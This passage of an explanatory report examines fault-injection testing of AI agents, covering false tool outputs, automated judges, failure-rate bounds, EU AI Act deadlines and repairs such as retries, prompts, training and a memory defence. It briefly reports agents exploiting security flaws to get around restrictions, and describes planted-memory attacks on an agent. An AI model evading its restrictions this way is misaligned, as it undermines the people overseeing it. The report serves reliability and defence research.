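But Luna's caution depended on a cue in the interface to read the reservation back. In a paired test with Luna and three other models, removing the cue reduced read-backs from 61 of 115 runs to 18. Timely evidence fell from 54 runs to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. An agent that makes a check in one test may therefore skip it when a developer rewords a tool's messages.

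The tool's specification also said that a success message meant the airline had saved the change. Rereading every record after each successful change would be wasteful when the tools are reliable. For a flight change that the customer can't easily reverse, one extra call seems justified, and it is fair to criticise an agent for skipping it. Skipping the check is a different weakness from ignoring evidence, though, and needs a different remedy. A program that automatically rereads the reservation would at least help DeepSeek V4 Pro see the contradiction, but DeepSeek Flash often saw it and adopted the false message anyway.

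The kind of failure a tester sees can also vary by chance. Three of the models ran each case up to three times, and in 11 of 89 combinations of case and model, the timing of the evidence changed category between runs. Testers therefore have to work out the order of events separately for each run.

### Can a program judge the runs?

Working out the order by hand is slow. For SSCBench, three people independently labelled 120 faulted runs and a fourth settled their disagreements. The researchers then checked several automated judges against these labels.

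A language model judge given the transcript, the tool descriptions and the airline's policy got an F1 score of 0.64 for recognising when the agent had adopted the fault. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that were real adoptions and the share of real adoptions that the judge flagged. When the researchers also told the judge what the fault was and what would refute it, its score rose to 0.82.

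That score is less impressive than it sounds, because agents adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs and a judge that always answered "adopted" would get 0.85. The informed judge wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 runs it judged where the agent encountered the fault without adopting it, but only 5 of 32 runs without a fault. It seems to have noticed that something was wrong with the tool and blamed the agent. It also found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false value in only 49% of the runs where the agent adopted the fault.

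AgentRx, a program for diagnosing failed agent runs, also scored 0.82 after the researchers adapted it. It detected at least 90% of adoptions when the evidence was timely or late, but only 9% when the evidence never appeared. This gap is serious because the evidence was absent in more than half of the adopted false-success runs.

SSCBench's automatic labels agreed with human labels on adoption in 111 of 120 runs. The automatic labels rely on a written specification of each fault and the evidence that would refute it, so a tester who wants similar accuracy has to write these specifications too.

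### No failures in 200 runs

A passed test is evidence about how often the agent fails, but it can't show that the agent never does. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 200 runs and no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. The tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that bound to one in 1,000. One failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 2.4% for 200 runs.

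The bound applies only to runs that contain the tested fault. If one payment in 500 loses its reply, and the agent charges the card again in at most 1.5% of those cases, this fault causes at most about three double charges per 100,000 payments. The calculation also assumes that the injected fault resembles the real one.

Reusing the same inputs weakens the bound on the failure rate. With all its safeguards on, Xu's runtime never repeated an action in 200 trials with crashes and replayed requests. If the trials were independent, the bound would be 1.5%. But Xu's whole study used 24 constructed cases. If the case alone determined whether the runtime failed, repeating a case would add no information, and the bound would be at least 12%.

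An even clearer example comes from Xu's trials without faults, where the full runtime wrongly blocked none of 1,000 permitted actions. Those trials used only six cases:

| Result | Bound if all trials are independent | Bound if only distinct cases count |
|---|---|---|
| No repeated action in 200 trials, from at most 24 cases | 1.5% | At least 12% |
| No wrongly blocked action in 1,000 trials, from 6 cases | 0.3% | 39% |

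The appropriate bound lies between the two columns, since a crash can occur at a slightly different moment in each trial. A tester could normally estimate how similar the trials of one case are by checking whether failures cluster in a few cases, but this is impossible when there are no failures. That is another reason to run new tasks instead of repeating old ones. Running the same inputs on both Windows and Linux, as Xu did, tests whether the result depends on the platform but adds no new cases.

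### Too many combinations to test

Even a low bound covers only the faults that the tester injected. Take AgentCheck's 12 types of fault and a task with 10 tool calls. The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of faults per run:

| Faults in the run | Calculation | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 × 12 | 120 |
| Two, at different calls | 45 pairs of calls × 12 × 12 | 6,480 |
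| Three, at different calls | 120 sets of calls × 12 × 12 × 12 | 207,360 |

At 200 runs per test, the single faults take 24,000 runs and the pairs take almost 1.3 million. These totals cover one task and one version of each fault. Each type of fault has many possible values, and an agent that would have questioned a stale departure time of 23:40 may be misled by 17:05.

Testers can't leave out the pairs, because most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied in conventional software needed more than one event to trigger them. Software testers sometimes save time by packing many pairs into each run. For this task, 169 well-chosen runs could in principle cover all 6,480 pairs, but the average run would have faults in nine of its ten calls. Few agents would get far enough to encounter the later faults, and the tester couldn't tell which pair had caused a failure.

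The table also assumes that every run makes the same ten calls. An agent whose first search fails may switch to another tool and never make the call where the second fault was to be injected. The run would then test only one fault, and the tester would notice only by checking that both took effect.

Guided methods such as lineage-driven fault injection and U-Fuzz are better than picking combinations at random, but when such a search stops finding failures, some may remain in the combinations it skipped.

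### When every component works

Even an exhaustive test of component faults would miss accidents in which every component works as specified. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls these component interaction accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements, and safety as the absence of unacceptable losses. Reliable components can therefore form an unsafe system if their requirements are incompatible.

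Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals. Engineers expected this and didn't regard it as a failure. But the software's designers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements.

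The lander sent no data during its descent, so this is only the most probable cause. Young said in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* that extensive tests supported it over several alternatives, such as a bad landing site or a parachute that covered the lander. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that investigators also blamed missing computer code and inadequate software testing. An engineer could reasonably call the missing code a fault. Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, a mistake in a specification can be a fault even if every component follows the specification.

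A list of broken components would not have included this problem, because the legs weren't broken. A tester could have found it by injecting a landing signal during a simulated descent, but only if someone had thought to inject a normal signal.

A similar accident could happen to the flight agent. Suppose a customer who lives in Seattle needs a taxi in Denver for the 19:15 flight. The search tool gives the departure in Denver time, and the agent asks for a taxi at 17:00. The taxi service interprets pick-up times in the time zone of the customer's home address, so the taxi comes at 18:00 Denver time, an hour late. Every tool has followed its specification. An injector that breaks one tool at a time would not reveal the mismatch. A complete run without injected faults might reveal it, if the customer is from out of town and the scorer checks when the taxi comes.

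Fault injection can still find bad interactions, despite Leveson's argument. Netflix's injected delay exposed one between a timeout and a thread pool, neither of which was wrong by itself. But fault injection finds only the interactions that the chosen faults provoke.

Agents give a system another way to cause harm when no tool is broken. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents exploited previously unknown security flaws to get around restrictions on their work. Hochstein, a reliability engineer, argues that the agents hadn't exactly made a mistake, but had pursued their goals in ways that people would not. The exploited flaws were faults in the software, but no tool had to fail or return a false value for the agents to behave this way. Hochstein also predicts that agents will one day make an outage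 worse by trying to repair it, which a test could examine by measuring the damage that each attempted repair causes.

Safety and reliability can also conflict. An agent that keeps looking for another way to finish a task will complete more tasks than one that stops when it is unsure, but it may do more harm. A tester who scores only completed tasks will rate the first agent higher, even for work where stopping is safer.

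### Fault injection in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Fault injection can support specific claims within it, such as "If the payment service's reply is lost, the agent charges the card twice in less than 1% of cases." About 300 independent runs with no double charge would support this claim with 95% confidence. If the tester plans to allow one double charge, the test needs about 475 runs. The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

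The evidence should include logs showing that the fault took effect, the number of distinct tasks, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. If the developer replaces the model, the old runs provide little evidence of how the new one will respond to a lost reply. A test of the payment service's duplicate protection may still be valid, because the protection works the same way whichever model makes the request.

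The rest of the safety case needs other evidence. Service logs can show how often replies are lost. An analysis that starts from the harm, such as a customer paying twice, can reveal causes that aren't on the list of component faults. For example, two agents might handle the same request and each correctly charge the customer once.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest technical requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would generally qualify, while one that changes flight reservations probably wouldn't. *Article 15* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures, but doesn't mention fault injection or set a maximum failure rate.

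The European Commission's *Article 9* separately requires developers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The payment claim above uses double charges as the metric and 1% as the threshold. If a developer reported only that the agent "passed fault-injection testing", a regulator could not judge whether the threshold was strict enough.

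Testing the backups also matters, because they can cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium, added as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Automatic retries caused a milder version of this problem in Li's experiments by making agents repeat more actions.

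Neither requirement applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

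The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. The others were still in development, so developers had no harmonised standard that specified which faults to inject or how many runs to make.

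Until one appears, fault-injection results can still form part of a developer's evidence. A compliance checklist in *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes recorded tests of the system under "difficult or imperfect conditions". That item requires only that the developer has completed and recorded the tests, so a report showing that the agent failed most of them would also satisfy it.

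## Does fault injection lead to more robust agents?

Fault injection makes an agent more robust only if someone uses the failures to repair it. Repairs have worked well for faults that come with an error message. They have usually helped less with values that are wrong but plausible. Few researchers have checked whether a repair also works on faults they didn't use to develop it.

### The repair loop

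Suppose the flight agent books flight 212 after a search returns the stale time of 18:40. A developer can use the injector to test a repair:

1. Reproduce the failure. Run the task with the same fault several times, because the agent may fail in only some runs.
2. Change one thing, for example by telling the agent to repeat the search before it books.
3. Rerun the identical fault, and check in the log that it took effect.
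4. Rerun tasks without faults, to see whether the change has made the agent slower or less accurate.
5. Try faults that played no part in designing the change.

The new instruction would pass step 3 if only the first search returned a stale result. It would fail step 5 if the tester made every search return 18:40, because the second search would then return the same wrong time as the first.

AgentCheck automates the first three steps. It reports "fix_confirmed" if the repaired agent passes every check it previously failed, even if it now fails checks it previously passed. Mazumder and Lia warn that this result covers only one fault in one scenario.

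Step 5 also reduces the risk of mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose an agent passes 40% of stale-data scenarios on average, and a developer tries ten useless changes on the same ten scenarios. If the results are independent, there is about a 43% chance that at least one change will appear to raise the score to seven or more. Testing that change on new scenarios would usually show that it didn't help.

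### Retries and filters

Mazumder and Lia tested several fixes on Llama 3.3 70B, their weakest agent. Each fix is ordinary code around the tools, and each row covers ten scenarios:

| Fault | No fix | Retry | Handling of changed formats | Filter for hidden instructions | All fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
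| Stale value | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Contradiction between tools | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Retries solved the timeouts completely and did nothing for stale values, because a stale reply gives the program no reason to call again.

The result for refused permissions probably overstates the benefit of retrying. AgentCheck's injector changes only one reply, so a second call reaches the real tool and succeeds. On a real service, a user who lacks permission will normally still lack it a second later. Testing with a permanent version of the same fault would show that the retry works only because the injected fault is temporary.

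Other entries are hard to explain. The agent passed all ten server-error scenarios with a filter for hidden instructions, which has no obvious way to help with server errors. It handled fewer timeouts with all the fixes combined than with retries alone. Some of this may be variation between runs, so a developer should repeat such a comparison before choosing a fix.

Mazumder and Lia suggest timestamp checks for stale data. These would have worked in their India example, where the outdated population figure came with the year 2011. But the check would also need the user's question, since the 2011 census is the right source for a question about 2011.

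### Telling the agent to be careful

A warning in the prompt costs almost nothing to add. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues told agents that tools might fail and described how to respond. These are the success rates without and with the warning:

| Model | No fault | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.3% → 68.8% | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
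| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% → 76.3% | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% → 74.8% | 8.0% → 14.8% | 8.5% → 17.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5% → 55.5% | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% |

Gemini's gain is far too large to be chance, but MiniMax hardly improved. Gemini's loss on clean tasks was smaller than one standard error, and the average loss across all nine models was half a point. It is unclear whether the clean runs included the warning, because Zhu and colleagues describe it as a prompt for the faulted tasks.

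The warning told agents to check that fields were present, values were reasonable and types matched. That describes many of the defects that ToolMaze injects, so this was not a test on unfamiliar faults. A departure time of 18:40 would pass all three checks.

Other experiments with advice were less encouraging. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models detected 91.3% of faults that came with an error but only 58.8% of wrong but well-formed values. Prompting the models to check after each call did not close the gap.

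*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026; not the Gupta who wrote ReliabilityBench) tested recovery advice on agents that managed files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a site for software projects. In three comparisons with a neutral reminder, the first version of the advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points. The last two results are inconclusive because some outcomes were missing.

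Sachin Gupta then revised the advice and tested it on six related tasks that had not been used to develop it. Agents with the advice succeeded in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. This is some of the best evidence that a repair carries over to new tasks, although 192 runs on six tasks are little evidence of how it would do on other kinds of work. The advice helped GPT-4o mini, a very old model, but the newer GPT and Claude models had no room to improve because they already completed every task that was still possible.

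Yang and colleagues compared three instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to check results against what it already knew, "verify" told it to investigate conflicts with more tool calls, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts to the user. Without any of these instructions, the adoption rate was 75% for web search, 39% for the sub-agent and 40% for the code executor. In each cell below, the first figure is the change in accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the change in the adoption rate when it was wrong, both in percentage points:

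| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 / −7.8 | −4.4 / −9.7 | +0.2 / −9.0 |
| Verify | 0 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −3.8 | +0.1 / −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 / −3.4 | −1.7 / −1.0 | +0.1 / −1.6 |

"Compare" reduced adoption the most for search, but it also cost 3.3 points of accuracy when the results were correct. Even if every false answer that the agent avoided became a correct one, the instruction would pay off only when the share of false results, *x*, satisfies

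7.8*x* > 3.3(1 − *x*)

which means that about 30% of searches would have to be false. "Verify" had no such cost, so it is the better default. More searching couldn't help much, though, because every search returned the same false answer.

Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the false search results. Adoption was 75.4% without labels, 74.9% with the label "High" and 70.3% with "Low". The effect is small, and a search provider could use such labels only if it knew which results were doubtful. The researchers labelled only false results, so the experiment doesn't show how often a mistaken "Low" would make an agent reject a correct result.

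### Training on injected faults

Training could in principle teach an agent when to doubt a tool, but the attempts by Yang and colleagues achieved little. They trained three open-weight models on false search results, using different questions from those in the test:

- Training on examples of agents that resisted false results didn't reliably help. Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate rose from 67.2% to 71.6%, and its accuracy with correct results fell from 95.5% to 91.9%.
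- Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers largely preserved accuracy but increased adoption in two of the three models.

The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. They computed the average difference between the states after correct and false calculations, then added a multiple of it while the model solved new problems. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of state apart almost perfectly, which fits the doubts that some models expressed in their reasoning. Steering generally made the models less likely to adopt false results. With a mild setting, Qwen3 30B also became more accurate on false results and no less accurate on correct ones, but the other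 two models didn't gain much accuracy. At the strongest setting, all three did worse even when the tool was right. The test problems were new, but their results were corrupted in the same way as those used to compute the difference.

The results look much better for visible errors. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, injected failures into recorded tool use and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each. They trained four models on more than 50,000 of these records. When an error occurs in use, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored examples and applies its remedy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of failures it recovered from was:

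| Version | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21.8% |
| Trained, without the lookup | 48.6% |
| Trained, with the lookup | 79.8% |

The lookup therefore accounts for more than half of the gain. Many of its remedies are fixed rules that need no language model, such as retrying with increasing delays after error 500, or stopping and reporting after error 403 (permission denied). AgentCheck's retry broke the second rule and still got a perfect score.

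Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN also works on errors outside its stored examples. However, the recovery rates for these new errors match those of the main test to one decimal place for all four models, which makes it doubtful that they were measured separately. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recoveries, so PALADIN may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5 would score highly.

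*Bench2Robust* (2026) adds that PALADIN's training doesn't control whether a task is still possible after the fault. An agent that trains mostly on solvable cases may learn to keep trying when it should stop. The same paper describes a stricter design, RobustBench-TC, which uses failed tool responses for testing but not for training.

### Reviewers and memory repair

Another approach is to have something other than the acting agent look for errors. Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of reviewing on teams of agents that write programs. A "Challenger" instruction lets every agent question the messages it receives, and an "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. These are the scores of a three-agent pipeline:

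| Condition | No reviewing | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injected fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent's instructions made faulty | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| One agent's messages corrupted | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Using the Challenger and the Inspector together recovered 96% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from corrupted messages, without lowering the score on clean tasks. Huang and colleagues modelled the Challenger on the injector that rewrites instructions and the Inspector on the one that corrupts messages. Each also worked on the other injector's faults, which is modest evidence that the repairs aren't tied to one kind of fault. But the experiment used very old models and covered only programming, where a reviewer can often find a mistake by reading the code. An Inspector reading a message with the wrong departure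 time would have nothing to check it against.

For false memories, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose DREAM, which makes suspicious entries harder to retrieve instead of deleting them. Each entry has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the agent retrieves the entries with the highest scores:

score = *w* × similarity to the request

DREAM adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each entry's meaning and measures how well the entry withstands it. It reduces the weight of entries that do unusually badly over repeated rounds, and restores the weight of entries that stay stable and have proved useful.

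In one test, an attacker planted memories in a health-records agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. The attack succeeded in every case without a defence and in 2.1% of cases with DREAM, while accuracy on ordinary requests rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. DREAM needs careful tuning, because setting the penalty for suspicious entries too high cut a question-answering agent's accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%.

DREAM would probably not help with accidental errors such as the stale departure time. In Liu and colleagues' design, an entry has a key (an earlier request) and a value (the answer), and the noise test uses only the key. A note with the key "Friday flight to Chicago" gets the same result whether its value is 18:40 or 16:40. DREAM separately records how useful each entry has been, and only that record could lower the weight of the wrong note. Known weaknesses of the attacks in the main tests also inspired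 the noise test, so those attacks don't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar one.

### When an agent ignores a correct tool

Rewarding an agent for doubt may teach it to reject good information. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often agents already do this. In 750 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, a tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers, such as a new share price, and the agent should use the tool's value.

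Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the tool's result in only 0.7% to 5.5% of these tasks. The other two, both old Llama models, ignored it in 11% and 30%. Skipping the tool altogether was more common, at 12% to 29%. Soni tested no agents that had learned to doubt their tools, so these rates are a baseline. A developer could run the same tasks before and after a repair to see whether either rate has risen.

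In both ToolFailBench and the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, a tool contradicts the model's memory. The tool is right in ToolFailBench but wrong in the search experiment. GPT-5.4 mini ignored the tool in 5.5% of ToolFailBench tasks and adopted 72% of the false search results. Making the model more sceptical of tools in general would lower the second figure but raise the first. To do well on both, an agent needs evidence of whether the tool is right, such as a date or an independent source.

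False alarms are already common. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of baseline cases where none existed. Suppose one task in 100 contains a plausible wrong value and the rest have no fault. At the measured rates, agents would correctly report a problem in 0.6% of all tasks and raise a false alarm in 26.5%. Only about one warning in 46 would be correct, so users would soon stop reading the warnings.

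### What ordinary code can fix

Code is the cheaper remedy whenever a fixed rule can recognise the fault:

| Fault | What code can do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A search times out | Retry a few times, with growing delays | Whether to use another tool or stop |
| A payment times out | Check what happened, and reuse the same idempotency key | What to do if the outcome stays unknown |
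| A price is negative or a field is missing | Reject the reply | Where else to get the value |
| A value is old and carries a date | Apply an age limit | Whether old data suits this question |
| Two sources disagree | Detect the conflict | Which source to believe |
| A value is wrong but plausible, with no date | Consult an independent source, if one exists | Whether the check is worth its cost |
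| The answer is about something else | Compare names, dates and units | Whether the answer fits the request |

Even simple rules need testing on tasks without injected faults and on other kinds of faults. Retrying a search is safe, but Li found that retrying a payment is not always safe.

A developer can sometimes turn a question of judgement into a rule by storing the user's requirements as data. If the flight agent's program records "departs after 17:00", it can check the reservation against that limit after every change. It would then detect that flight 212, which actually departs at 16:40, breaks the limit, whether the cause was a stale search or a planner that lost the limit. The language model still has to extract the limit correctly from the customer's message. Someone also has to write a rule for each kind of requirement, which is practical for departure times but much harder for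 a request like "a flight that isn't too tiring".
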